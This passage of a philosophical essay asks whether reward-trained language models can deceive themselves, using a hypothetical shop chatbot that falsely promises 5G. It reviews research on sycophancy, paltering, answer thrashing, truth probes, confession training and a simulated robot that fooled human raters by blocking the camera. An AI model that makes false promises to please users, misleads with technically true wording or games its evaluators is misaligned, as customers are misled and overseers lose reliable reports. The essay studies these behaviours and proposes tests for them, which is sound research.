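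### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues measured the chatbot's belief as the probability of a "yes" when it had to answer with a single digit. After training, the chatbot often promised features that it had rated as unlikely. Liang and colleagues conclude that training made it less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

They express the gap between belief and claim as a number, the Bullshit Index. ("Bullshit" here means speech that is indifferent to truth, a sense they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.) The index is

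Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's degree of belief in each statement and its claim, which counts as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". In full,

r = (average belief when it claims "true" − average belief when it claims "false") / (standard deviation of its beliefs) × √(q(1 − q))

where q is the proportion of statements that it claims are true. If a model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly, r is 1 and the index is 0. If the claims have no connection with the beliefs, the index is 1. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also have an index of 0, because a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth.

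For example, imagine three chatbots that sell ten phones, of which five have 5G.

| Chatbot | Degree of belief that a phone has 5G | Phones that it says have 5G | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 for the five with 5G, 0.1 for the other five | The five that have it | 0 |
| Insincere | The same | Those five and three others | 0.5 |
| Convinced by its own promises | 0.9 for those eight, 0.1 for the other two | The same eight | 0 |

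The insincere chatbot and the convinced one tell customers the same things, but their indices differ because only the convinced one believes its false promises. The convinced chatbot is the one that might be self-deceived, yet its index is as low as the honest chatbot's.

In the experiment, training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). If the chatbot had come to believe what it told customers, the index should not have risen. The increase is the most direct evidence about premise 4 in the shop, and it counts against the premise.

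The evidence isn't decisive, because the index measures how closely claims follow beliefs, not whether the beliefs are accurate. Training could have made the chatbot somewhat more optimistic about every phone and its promises even more optimistic. Adding the same amount to every belief doesn't change a correlation. To find out whether the chatbot's view of the phones had changed, we would need to compare its measured beliefs with the table before and after training.

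A high index doesn't always mean indifference either. Suppose the insincere chatbot gives the three phones it lies about a 12% chance of having 5G and the last two an 8% chance, and says "yes" whenever the chance is above 10%. Its index is then about 0.47, even though each claim depends on its beliefs. This chatbot follows the error-cost rule with a very low threshold. It would be reckless, but not indifferent to which phones have 5G in the way the word "bullshit" suggests.

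### How good the measure of belief is

When the table doesn't specify a feature, the best answer is "unknown", but the belief question made the chatbot divide its probability between yes and no. A figure near 50% might mean that the chatbot had noticed the gap in the table, or only that it had no firm tendency to write the digit for either answer.

*Are language models rational?* proposes a similar measure, which divides the probability that a model assents to a statement by the probability that it either assents or dissents. But the paper says this measure captures only "revealed belief" and won't work for a model that can lie. That is a serious limitation here, because the comparison is meant to find out whether the chatbot says things it doesn't believe. We have to assume that the chatbot is candid when it picks a digit, even if it wasn't candid with the customer.

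This assumption could fail in two ways, with opposite effects on the index. Training might have made the chatbot say "yes" to any question about a desirable feature, including the belief question. That would have moved its measured beliefs closer to its promises and lowered the index. Since the index rose anyway, the true gap between belief and claim might be larger than the measured one. Alternatively, training on long, friendly replies might have made the chatbot worse at answering with a single digit. That would have added random error to its measured beliefs, weakening the correlation and raising the index even if the chatbot believed everything it told customers.

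The chatbot might also believe a promise only while making it. Rex misread the referees' comments when he first saw them and understood them a few days later. If we had questioned him only then, we would have missed his self-deception. We could miss the chatbot's in much the same way if we asked what it believes only outside the sales conversation. It would be better to examine its internal states while it promises 5G.

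Both chatbots were small, and the gap between what a model knows and what it says might be wider or narrower in larger models. Liang and colleagues calculated the index for two larger models on another test, in which an assistant ought to disclose a drawback, such as the high risk of an investment fund. The results were 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, close to total indifference, but a usually honest model could also score this high because every scenario contained a real drawback. If a model is nearly certain of every drawback, its beliefs hardly vary, so its claims can't correlate with them much. In addition, the printed correlations of −0.48 and −0.13 would give indices of 0.52 and 0.87, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

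The way the trained chatbot misled people provides some further evidence. It did more of what Liang and colleagues call paltering, using true statements to give a false impression. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The table listed the filter for two of the three machines and didn't specify whether the cheapest had one. The trained chatbot said the cheapest one "may meet your requirement" and praised its other features. Such careful wording would suggest that a person knew what he was avoiding, but in a language model it might only mean that vague praise had earned more reward than a plain answer.

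### The internal record before and after post-training

Researchers can also examine a model's activations without relying on a second answer. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for two model families, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, comparing each pre-trained model with a version trained to imitate sample answers and with the finished assistant.

Researchers gave language models simple statements, such as "The city of New York is in the United States", and recorded the activations at one layer, which is one of the successive stages of calculation that text passes through. The activations for each statement are a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The line from the average point for false statements to the average point for true ones gives a direction in that space. The further a statement lies along this direction, the more the model seems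 to treat it as true.

This direction was nearly the same before and after post-training. When Du and colleagues applied a probe made from the pre-trained Llama to the finished assistant, it correctly classified 95.9% of statements about cities, compared with 94.7% for a probe made from the assistant itself. Across six subjects, using the pre-trained model's probe changed accuracy by less than four percentage points.

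The direction also affects what the models answer, so it meets the requirement of use better than a mere probe does. Du and colleagues shifted a model's activations along the direction while the model was judging a statement, which pushed its answer from "false" towards "true" or the reverse. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became certain of the opposite answer. The direction from the pre-trained Llama scored between 0.66 and 0.90 when applied to the assistant, about as well as the assistant's own direction did.

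Their method can detect changes made by post-training. Du and colleagues found a direction in the finished Llama's activations that controlled its refusals, and removing it cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 1%. When they instead removed the corresponding direction found in the pre-trained model, the finished model still refused 95% of the time. So post-training had largely replaced the refusal direction while barely changing the other.

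Reward could still change a model's beliefs. Training could preserve the direction for truth but move a particular statement along it, from the false end to the true end, just as a fever moves the mercury in a thermometer without changing the scale. Premise 4 requires a movement of this kind. The experiment was unlikely to cause one, since the statements were simple and there was no user to please. The models had also gone through ordinary post-training, which wasn't designed only to satisfy people. But the result does provide a way to test the premise. Someone could make a probe from the shopping chatbot before it is trained for satisfaction, then use it afterwards to check whether the chatbot represents a phone as having 5G when it promises 5G.

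Du and colleagues also looked for where the models store facts. They gave a model the false statement "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaced one of its internal states with the matching state from a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France". If the model's answer then switched from "false" to "true", that state must have carried some of the relevant information. The states that mattered were almost the same before and after post-training, and for the Llama models the two patterns correlated at about 0.98 or higher.

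But the contents of those states had partly changed. States copied from the pre-trained model almost always worked in the assistant, while those copied the other way often failed. Du and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and develops new ones. *The Obfuscation Atlas* also reports that a model's internal representations can drift during reinforcement learning.

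So training does change the model's internal representations, but neither finding shows that a pleasing falsehood replaced a truth. The new representations might contain the same facts in a form that suits conversation. This drift also makes premise 4 harder to test, because an old probe may stop working even if the model has lost no information. If a probe no longer detected that a phone lacked 5G, the chatbot might have come to believe its promise, or it might only have changed how it stores the fact.

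### How a user's opinion displaces the right answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, studied what happens inside a model when a user wants, or at least expects, to hear something false. They took multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects and added a remark from the user endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". Seven models with roughly seven billion parameters agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, with individual rates from 46.6% to 95.1%.

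Wang and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to find where the wrong answer took over. It applies the model's final output step to the activations at each earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. In the first ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out. The results with and without the remark diverged at around layers 16 to 19. Without the remark, the right answer became the more likely output, while with it the output shifted towards the user's answer, which was dominant by about layer 19.

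In the measurements, the model never came to strongly prefer the right answer once the user had given an opinion. This suggests that the user's opinion kept the model from working out the right answer, which is a little different from what the paper's title implies, that the model reaches the truth and then overrides it.

That makes premise 4 more plausible here than in the shop, since the user's opinion seems to interfere with how the model arrives at an answer, not only with what it says. But it makes premise 5 harder to defend. The model can often answer the same question correctly when nobody gives an opinion, so it has internal knowledge in the sense of information that we can recover by asking differently. Allison's evidence, however, is available to her while she misjudges her daughter. If the right answer doesn't form at all when the user gives an opinion, the model is more like a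 person who fails to recall a fact.

The logit lens can't settle whether the model believes the rewarded answer, because it shows only what the model would output if a layer's activations were decoded directly. The layer might contain information about the right answer in a form that this decoding misses. A truth probe like Du and colleagues', applied during the same run, could help detect that information.

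Wang and colleagues also tried to show that the late layers cause the agreement. They copied activations from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it, and Llama's agreement fell by 36%. When they copied in the other direction, agreement rose to 47%. However, they made the swap at layer 32, the last one. They chose it because the two kinds of run differed most there, although elsewhere they place the greatest difference around layer 23. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* explains that a model predicts the next token solely from its last layer's state at the last token, so replacing that state should change the answer whichever layer the sycophancy began in. The evidence about layers 16 to 19 is more informative, but it is only correlational.

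Two other results suggest that the models were responding to the user rather than weighing her opinion as evidence. The models agreed about as often with users who called themselves beginners as with those who claimed to be experts, with differences of at most 4.4% for any model. They also agreed more when the user wrote "I believe" than when she reported what another person believed, by 13.6% on average, even if that person was described as equally expert. A careful reasoner would trust experts more, and would give the user's opinion about the same weight as that of an equally expert third person.

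A motive to please her might explain this, but there are more ordinary explanations. Wang and colleagues found that the models' internal states for the different levels of expertise largely overlapped, so the models may barely have registered the credentials. However, Guo and colleagues, whose tests included larger models, found that authority did matter. Three of the seven models had not been tuned to follow instructions, so they can't have learnt to agree from a reward for pleasing users. A text predictor might write "B" because answers often repeat an option that somebody has just mentioned.

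### Working out one answer and writing another

Retained knowledge is easiest to recognise when a model openly contradicts itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its public report on testing the model, has a section on "answer thrashing". In *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video about the card, Papirus describes a mathematics problem for which training had supplied a wrong answer. The model calculated that the answer was 24 but wrote 48, then did the same again, and at one point wrote, "I think a demon has possessed me."

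If this second-hand account is right, training had made the model more likely to write 48 without changing how it solved the problem. That supports premise 5, because the information in favour of 24 was still there and guided the model's reasoning. But it goes against premise 4, at least for this problem. A self-deceived mathematician would find a slip in her calculation, or another way to read the question, that made 48 look right. Howe and Carroll's models produced rationalisations rather like this, but Claude kept writing 48 and then rejecting it.

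The requirement of use also implies that, if the model believed either answer, it believed 24. The model relied on 24 in its working and in its attempts to correct itself, and gave 48 only as the final answer.

According to Papirus, Anthropic also found internal features associated with panic, frustration and anxiety during these episodes. These may resemble the tension that many philosophers see in self-deception, which comes from doubts about something the person is inclined to believe, but nothing suggests that the model was inclined to believe 48. It's also hard to see a motive for the error, since 48 was a mistake in the training material and not an answer that anybody hoped for.

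Similar episodes have occurred in a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Answer Thrashing*, which summarizes what that model's system card reports, describes one in which the model kept writing 81.0 milliwatts although its reasoning had led to 405 or 810. In another, it tried to write one name in some code but repeatedly wrote a different one. The wrong name wouldn't please anyone more than the right one, so a model's output can conflict with its reasoning even when the output isn't flattering. The episodes appeared in about 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, and the model usually recovered.

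Answer thrashing shows that training can make a model give a wrong answer it doesn't believe, but not how often training changes the belief too. We notice these cases because the reasoning and the answer disagree. If training had also changed the reasoning, the model would have reasoned its way to 48 without any conflict, and a reader would have taken the answer for an ordinary mistake.

### What a confession would reveal

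Developers can also try to get a model to tell the truth after it has given a false answer. OpenAI has worked on training models to confess. In a simple version for the shop, the chatbot would answer the customer and then write a separate report on whether anything it had said was untrue. The report would earn reward only if it was accurate. Confessing wouldn't affect the chatbot's reward for satisfying the customer, so it would have no incentive to cover up a lie.

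Suppose the chatbot promises 5G and then admits that the table lists the phone as lacking it. This would support premise 5, since the chatbot could hardly make that admission reliably without information that favoured the truth. It would also make the chatbot look more like a salesman than like Allison, who wouldn't admit if asked that her daughter had learning difficulties.

Yet the chatbot might have misread the table when it spoke to the customer and read it correctly when it wrote the confession. The table is still in its input, and an unbiased reader could find the same error by comparing the table with the promise. To check for this, researchers could remove the table before asking for the confession, then compare the chatbot with another copy that had seen the conversation but never the table. If the chatbot identified its false promises much better than the copy did, it must have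 kept some information about the phones from when it made the promises.

Training a chatbot to confess could also teach it a shortcut. If its cheerful promises about the cheapest phone are usually false, it could earn reward by confessing to all of them, regardless of what it had represented as true when it made them. To test for this, researchers would need to include cheerful promises that were true and check whether it confessed to those as well.

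A chatbot that failed to confess might be concealing what it knew, or it might have lost the information. But if it denied the error even when only honesty earned reward, and a probe detected that it still had the information, it would be a much better candidate for self-deception than a chatbot that admitted everything as soon as the customer had gone.

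## Self-deception, lying, indifference to truth or plain error

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, suggest that language models may already have begun to deceive themselves, because they sometimes explain an answer with reasons that had little to do with how they reached it. The survey is mostly about AI systems that mislead people, from a program that bluffs at poker to chatbots that flatter their users. In standard cases of self-deception, they write, people use motivated reasoning to explain their bad behaviour, which shields them from unpleasant truths.

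### The evidence for the claim

Park and colleagues describe two experiments by Miles Turpin and his co-workers. In one, a model saw sample multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always (a). It then gave convoluted explanations of why (a) had to be the answer to a new question.

The other experiment tested for stereotypes. The experimenters gave GPT-3.5 a passage about a Black man and a White woman, one asking about prices and the other fidgeting, and asked which of them was trying to buy drugs. "Can't answer" was an option, and surely the best one. When the man asked about prices, the model chose him and gave that as the sign of a buyer. When the experimenters swapped the details, it chose him again and gave fidgeting as the sign, and neither explanation gave his race as a reason.

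These explanations were misleading, but neither experiment shows a motive. As far as anyone knows, the model had no wish for the answer to be (a) and had just picked up a pattern. Its choice of the man probably reflects stereotypes in the text it learned from. If a person had made that choice, we might also suspect that he wanted to think of himself as fair, and that this stopped him from noticing his prejudice. A model could have a comparable motive if judges had marked down answers that appealed to race. But we would need to compare it with a copy trained without those judges, and even then it might have left out race only to satisfy them.

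Park and colleagues say only that the behaviour "may be analogous" to self-deception, and they concede that self-deception is hard to distinguish from ordinary error. Their definition of deception doesn't help to distinguish them. They call a system deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system itself has beliefs. This works when the victim is a person, because people clearly have beliefs, but a model can deceive itself only if it has beliefs too. Thormann also objects that definitions based on behaviour don't consistently distinguish deception from mere error.

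Sycophancy would have been a better example, since a sycophantic model favours an answer that somebody welcomes. Park and colleagues discuss it separately and consider its cause unclear. They report research in which larger models were more sycophantic but further reinforcement learning made no difference, and they suggest on this basis that sycophancy may be a sophisticated kind of imitation. Later work by Shapira and colleagues gives more reason to think that reward contributes to it.

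Philosophers writing about deception in language models since then seem to have focused on whether models deceive other people. For example, Dung (2025) argues in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* that a system can deceive only if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals.

### What the rival descriptions require

Suppose six human sales assistants each tell a customer that a phone has 5G when it doesn't. They could all say the same words for different reasons.

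| Description | What the assistant believes | Why he says that the phone has 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | It has no 5G | He wants the customer to believe that it does |
| Bullshit | Anything, or nothing | He wants a sale and doesn't care whether the claim is true |
| Indoctrination | It has 5G | The shop taught him so because this suits the shop |
| Trained habit | Anything, or nothing | Saying "yes" has become automatic |
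| Plain error | It has 5G | He read the wrong line of the table |
| Self-deception, on Mele's account | It has 5G | He wants it to be true, and this distorted his reading of the table |

The table uses the traditional definition of lying. Park and colleagues also mention a broader one from the philosopher Roy Sorensen, under which lying is just asserting what one doesn't believe. By that definition, an assistant who had no idea whether the phone had 5G would be lying if he said it did.

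Frankfurt would call this assistant's claim bullshit if the assistant didn't care whether it was true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead his listener away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, such as making a sale, and may happen to be right. The bullshitter also conceals how little the truth matters to him. So bullshit requires a motive but no particular belief, whereas self-deception on Mele's account requires both.

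A trained habit can mislead people without self-deception or lying. Park and colleagues describe a simulated robot that researchers at OpenAI trained to grasp a ball, using people's approval as the reward. The people watched from one camera angle, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to have grasped the ball. The reward made this misleading movement more common, but nothing suggests that the robot represented the ball as being in its hand or was aware of the people.

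Park and colleagues conclude that language models can state falsehoods that they know to be false. They cite an experiment by Andy Zou and others, who found a pattern in a model's activations that correlated with truthfulness. When the researchers subtracted the pattern and asked for a fact about the world, the model said that the highest mountain was in the United States. When they added the pattern and told the model to lie, it correctly placed the mountain in the Himalayas. The experiment suggests that a state related to truth affects what the model says. But the researchers produced the falsehood by altering the activations, so this isn't much evidence that a model would lie for purposes of its own.

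### Accounts on which the self-deceiver knows the truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her marks. When her teacher tries to talk about her poor grades, she rushes off. She ignores an email headed "your class performance" and dreads opening it. Ellen seems to know that she is doing badly, and some philosophers think that cases like hers are the real cases of self-deception.

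On Audi's account, Ellen unconsciously knows the truth but sincerely says that all is well. Tamar Gendler thinks that self-deceivers pretend, both to themselves and to others, and that the pretence guides much of what they say and do. Eric Funkhouser proposed that self-deceivers' false belief is about their own minds. Ellen doesn't believe that she is doing well, but she believes that she believes it. All three accounts can explain why she avoids her teacher, and none requires her to have a false belief about her marks.

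Lynch thinks people who know the truth and avoid facing it aren't deceived, and he calls them escapists. To find out what someone really believes, he looks at the risks they will take. In an example he borrows from Gendler, a man with a terminal diagnosis insists that he is well. He can then take a drug that would cure the illness but harm anyone who didn't have it, and he takes it. He risked nothing by saying he was well, even if it was false, but he could have died if he had refused the drug, so his decision to take it is much better evidence of what he believes.

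Researchers could adapt this test for the shopping chatbot by letting it attach a guarantee to any promise, with the shop paying if the promise is false. If the chatbot promised 5G to almost everyone but guaranteed it only for phones that the table lists as having it, this would suggest that it doesn't believe its false promises. However, the test would work only if the chatbot generally tried to save the shop money, because otherwise the possible loss wouldn't affect which promises it guaranteed.

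The accounts that Lynch rejects are also harder to apply to a chatbot than to Ellen. Audi's account requires us to distinguish a sincere avowal from a sales pitch. To count as sincere, the chatbot would at least have to say the same thing to an inspector when only accuracy earns reward. On Funkhouser's account, researchers would have to find a state that represents the chatbot as believing that the phone has 5G. The sentence "I believe it has 5G" wouldn't be enough, because training could have encouraged that output too.

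A chatbot that pretends for the reasons Gendler describes may look much like one that is playing a role. Dung and Thormann (2026) argue that role-play is inherently difficult to distinguish from intentional behaviour. Even if we could recognise role-play, that wouldn't establish self-deception, because a chatbot that plays a cheerful salesman for the customer's benefit needn't be pretending to itself.

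### Four cases in the shop

Suppose the chatbot's activations represent a phone as lacking 5G throughout the conversation, but it promises the customer 5G. On Mele's account this isn't self-deception, because the chatbot has no false belief about the phone. It might be lying, bullshitting or following a trained habit. On Audi's account it could be self-deceived if its avowal was sincere. The evidence from the shop favours this kind of case, since training widened the gap between the chatbot's promises and its measured beliefs. But we don't know whether the chatbot would have stood by its promises if an inspector had questioned it.

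The verdicts reverse if training has altered the internal record, so that the activations now mark the phone as having 5G. On Audi's account the chatbot isn't self-deceived, because it doesn't know the truth even unconsciously. Funkhouser's account requires a false belief about one's own beliefs, which the chatbot needn't have. Some philosophers would call its condition self-delusion instead. Mele's account requires a false belief, which the chatbot does have, but how it acquired that belief also matters. If a pull towards pleasing answers makes it misread the table, it is self-deceived. If training overwrote a fact stored in its parameters, it may not have mishandled any evidence, and so may not be self-deceived.

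A chatbot might also reason its way to the pleasing answer. It could note that the table lists the phone as lacking 5G, decide that the entry must be out of date, and conclude that the phone has 5G. It could then rely on this conclusion and recommend a mobile plan that works only with 5G. Howe and Carroll found that reward can bias a model's reasoning towards the answer it was trained to give. If a pull towards pleasing people caused the bias here, this chatbot would be the one most like Rex or Parker, because it would have considered the evidence and explained it away.

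However, the chatbot might recommend the 5G plan without believing its conclusion, because language models tend to write text that fits what comes before it. To check this, researchers could insert the same conclusion into the reasoning of a copy that was never rewarded for pleasing customers. If that copy recommended the plan equally often, the recommendation would be poor evidence of a motivated belief.

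*Think Before You Lie* (2026) finds that models recommend honesty more often when they reason first, and that this effect grows with the length of the reasoning. Small disturbances could also reverse deceptive answers. These results make it less likely that extra reasoning generally helps a model convince itself of a falsehood. But the experiments measured whether models would recommend deception, and a chatbot that misread its table might recommend complete honesty while giving the customer false information.

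In the last case, the model answers "yes" when asked whether a phone supports 5G and "no" when asked whether it works on 5G networks, although reward has favoured neither answer. None of these accounts treats this as self-deception, because nothing motivates the error. The case is a useful control because a test that classified this model as self-deceived would be detecting inconsistency rather than self-deception.

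| Case | If self-deception requires a false belief (Mele) | If an avowal, pretence or false belief about one's own belief is enough (Audi, Gendler, Funkhouser) | If the motive must also be the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internal record stays true and only the output pleases | No | Possibly, if the model isn't just performing for the customer | Only if a motive in the model sustains the avowal |
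| Training has shifted the internal record | Yes, if a motive makes the model misread evidence it still has | No, if nothing in the model still represents the truth | Only if the motive still operates when the model reads the evidence |
| The model reasons its way to the answer and relies on it | Yes, if it believes its conclusion and a motive biased the reasoning | Possibly, if it still knows the truth | Only if the motive steers the reasoning |
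| The answer changes with the wording, and reward favours neither | No | No | No |

### When the motive must be the model's own

The last column matters because reward might have given the chatbot only a tendency to say "yes". The promise would then be a habit, even if the chatbot repeated it to an inspector. If training had altered the internal record, the developers would have given the chatbot a false belief, and it wouldn't have deceived itself. The chatbot that reasons would still be a candidate for self-deception if its reasoning followed the customer's hopes. It might, for instance, dismiss the table as out of date when she wanted 5G, but trust the same table when she wanted a phone without it.

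Lying and bullshit also require a motive, and Dung's minimal condition for deceiving others mentions the system's own goals. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes intentional deception as deliberately fabricating or concealing information to serve a hidden objective. So someone who denies that the chatbot has motives can't say that it is lying rather than deceiving itself. She can only choose between descriptions that require no motive, such as habit and error.

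### Whether reward would favour self-deception

A function may be able to replace the motive. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, a journal article from 2025, argues that nobody can deceive by mistake and that Mele's account fails to exclude mere mistakes. It uses an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which two people's donkeys graze in the same field. If I shoot your donkey because I take it for mine, that is a mistake. If I aim at mine but it moves as I fire and I hit yours, that is an accident. Sid's belief that Roz loves him is not an accident, because his biased reasoning produced it. But he believes something false because he takes it to be true, which the article compares to shooting the wrong donkey by mistake.

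Mele could reply that Sid's mistake isn't like the one about the donkey, because what Sid wants explains it. The article's alternative is that people deceive themselves when their behaviour has the function of misleading and helps to mislead them, even if they don't intend it to.

We can look for the functions of a trained model's behaviour in what earned it reward. The false promise of 5G earned reward because the simulated customer accepted it, so its function is arguably to mislead customers. For the chatbot to deceive itself, its misreading of the table would need the function of misleading the chatbot. It is hard to see how training could have given the misreading this function, since the simulated customer never saw how the chatbot read the table.

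William von Hippel and Robert Trivers think natural selection gave people the capacity to deceive themselves because those who believe their own stories are better at deceiving others. Ryan McKay and Drazen Prelec object, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that disregard for the truth would deceive others just as well and leave the person with an accurate view of the world. The objection may underestimate how easily people give themselves away. But it seems right about a chatbot, which could earn the same reward whether it believed what it said or was indifferent to the truth.

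This could change if the judge also read the chatbot's reasoning. If the chatbot admitted in its reasoning that the phone had no 5G, it would undermine its promise. Dismissing the table as out of date would make the promise more believable, so reward would favour the misreading. We would then have reason to expect distorted reasoning, though a model could still write it without believing it.

### Retained and erased knowledge

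In the case for self-deception in models, premise 4 (that the bias reaches what the model believes) and premise 5 (that its own information favours the truth) seem to undermine each other. The better our evidence that the chatbot still knows that the phone lacks 5G, the less reason we have to think that it is deceived rather than saying something it doesn't believe. As training erases that knowledge, the chatbot has less to suppress, and once the knowledge is gone, the chatbot is simply wrong.

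The premises are compatible if the evidence is separate from the conclusion, as it is for Allison and for a chatbot with the table in its input. The two can also be separate when a model answers from memory. Suppose reward has led a model to believe an old phone has 5G. It may still have stored the facts that the phone came out in 2015 and that 5G phones went on sale in 2019. Together these facts show that the phone has no 5G, even if the model never connects them. So researchers who want to establish both premises should check whether the model has stored such evidence. Finding that it has stored the correct conclusion itself would weaken premise 4.

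A chatbot that reasons before it answers could escape the dilemma in this way, and researchers could check by applying a truth probe before, during and after its reasoning. Suppose the probe marks the phone as lacking 5G at first, but as having 5G from when the chatbot dismisses the table through to when it recommends the 5G plan. The chatbot would then have a false belief while the evidence against it was still in its input. If the probe marked the phone as lacking 5G throughout, the reasoning would look more like a rationalisation for the customer's benefit, or like pretence in Gendler's sense. Howe and Carroll's results don't show which happens.

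Graded belief offers another solution, since on Lynch's account a desire only has to make people overconfident in the answer they want. Lynch points out that the bias in Kunda's caffeine experiment was small. On the six-point scale, the women who drank a lot of caffeine rated their conviction at about 3 on average, and everyone else at about 3.5. If people who deceive themselves usually remain half-convinced of the truth, we shouldn't require a model to lose all trace of it before we call it self-deceived.

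Training a copy of the chatbot for accuracy could show how much confidence the evidence warrants. Suppose this copy gives a phone a 5% chance of having 5G when the table lists 5G as absent, and the chatbot trained to please gives it 30%. The second chatbot still has a good deal of information that favours the truth, but it is much too optimistic.

A loss of information could also raise the chatbot's confidence to 30%. If training had made it worse at reading the table, it would become less sure of everything, and a low probability would move towards 50%. We can distinguish the two explanations by looking at phones that do have 5G.

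| Chatbot | Confidence in 5G when the table lists it as absent | Confidence in 5G when the table lists it as present |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 5% | 95% |
| Has lost information | 30% | 70% |
| Biased towards 5G | 30% | 99% |

The biased chatbot multiplies the odds of 5G by eight in both columns. Its errors all favour the welcome answer, whereas the chatbot that has lost information also becomes too pessimistic about good phones. Graded belief can therefore make premises 4 and 5 compatible, although such a bias might still come from a false generalisation rather than a motive. If belief is graded, we also have to decide how large a deviation must be before we call it self-deception.

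Confidence can also change during an episode. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Chan and Rowbottom, a husband finds threatening evidence and loses confidence in his wife's fidelity. The evidence also reminds him how much he wants her to be faithful, so he concentrates on signs of her love and becomes more confident than he should be. A chatbot might likewise be 5% confident of 5G when it first reads the table, 60% confident once the customer says she needs it, and 5% confident again when an inspector asks. It would then find the truth more likely at some times and the falsehood more likely at others. But unless the changes followed what people hoped to hear, they could be ordinary inconsistency.

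### Remedies and blame

Developers who think a chatbot is lying can look for a difference between what it says and what it represents as true. Park and colleagues recommend "AI lie detectors" for this purpose, and think these detectors could reduce sycophancy as well as strategic deception. Such a detector would miss a chatbot that believed its own promises, because what it said would match what it represented as true. Developers would then need to compare what it represents as true with the table. They could, for example, have another model, which has not been rewarded for pleasing customers, read the same table and check the chatbot's claims.

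Philosophers recommend something similar for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can guard against self-deception by cultivating virtues such as impartiality and vigilance, and by joining communities that hold them to account. The second model would hold the first to account in the same way.

If training has erased a fact, the developers will have to supply it again, because checking the reasoning won't restore it. If the model is merely inconsistent, they may need to train it on more varied wordings. Changing the reward makes sense whenever reward produced the bias, whether the chatbot is lying or has come to believe what it says. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) distinguishes models that don't understand that their content is deceptive from models that present falsehoods despite knowing the truth.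 It reports that reinforcement learning with a measure called belief misalignment significantly reduced deception. But we couldn't tell from less deceptive output alone whether a model had previously been lying or mistaken.

Whether it makes sense to blame self-deceivers depends largely on how much control they have. Philosophers who think that self-deception is intentional can blame self-deceivers for what they intended. Mele doesn't think it has to be intentional, but holds that people can recognise and resist many of their biases. Neil Levy is more doubtful, because self-deceivers rarely know that a bias is affecting them. Nelkin suggests asking whether the person had the capacity to recognise reasons to take more care, and to act on them.

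A chatbot might have a limited version of this capacity. If we told it that customers had lost money because of its promises, it might reread the table and correct itself. Galeotti observes that people who come out of self-deception feel regret and shame at having fooled themselves, which could make them more careful in future. But the conversation doesn't change the chatbot's parameters, so it might apologize and then make the same false promise to the next customer, and blaming it would achieve very little.

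It makes more sense to blame the developers. Elizabeth Linehan argues that the more our actions could harm others, the more carefully we should scrutinise the beliefs that guide them. Developers who reward a chatbot for satisfying customers, when the customers can't check what it tells them, should expect some false promises and test for them. If they don't, they are responsible for the result whether the chatbot was lying, deceiving itself or following a habit. They couldn't excuse themselves by pointing out that the chatbot really believed the phone had 5G, because their training would have caused that belief.
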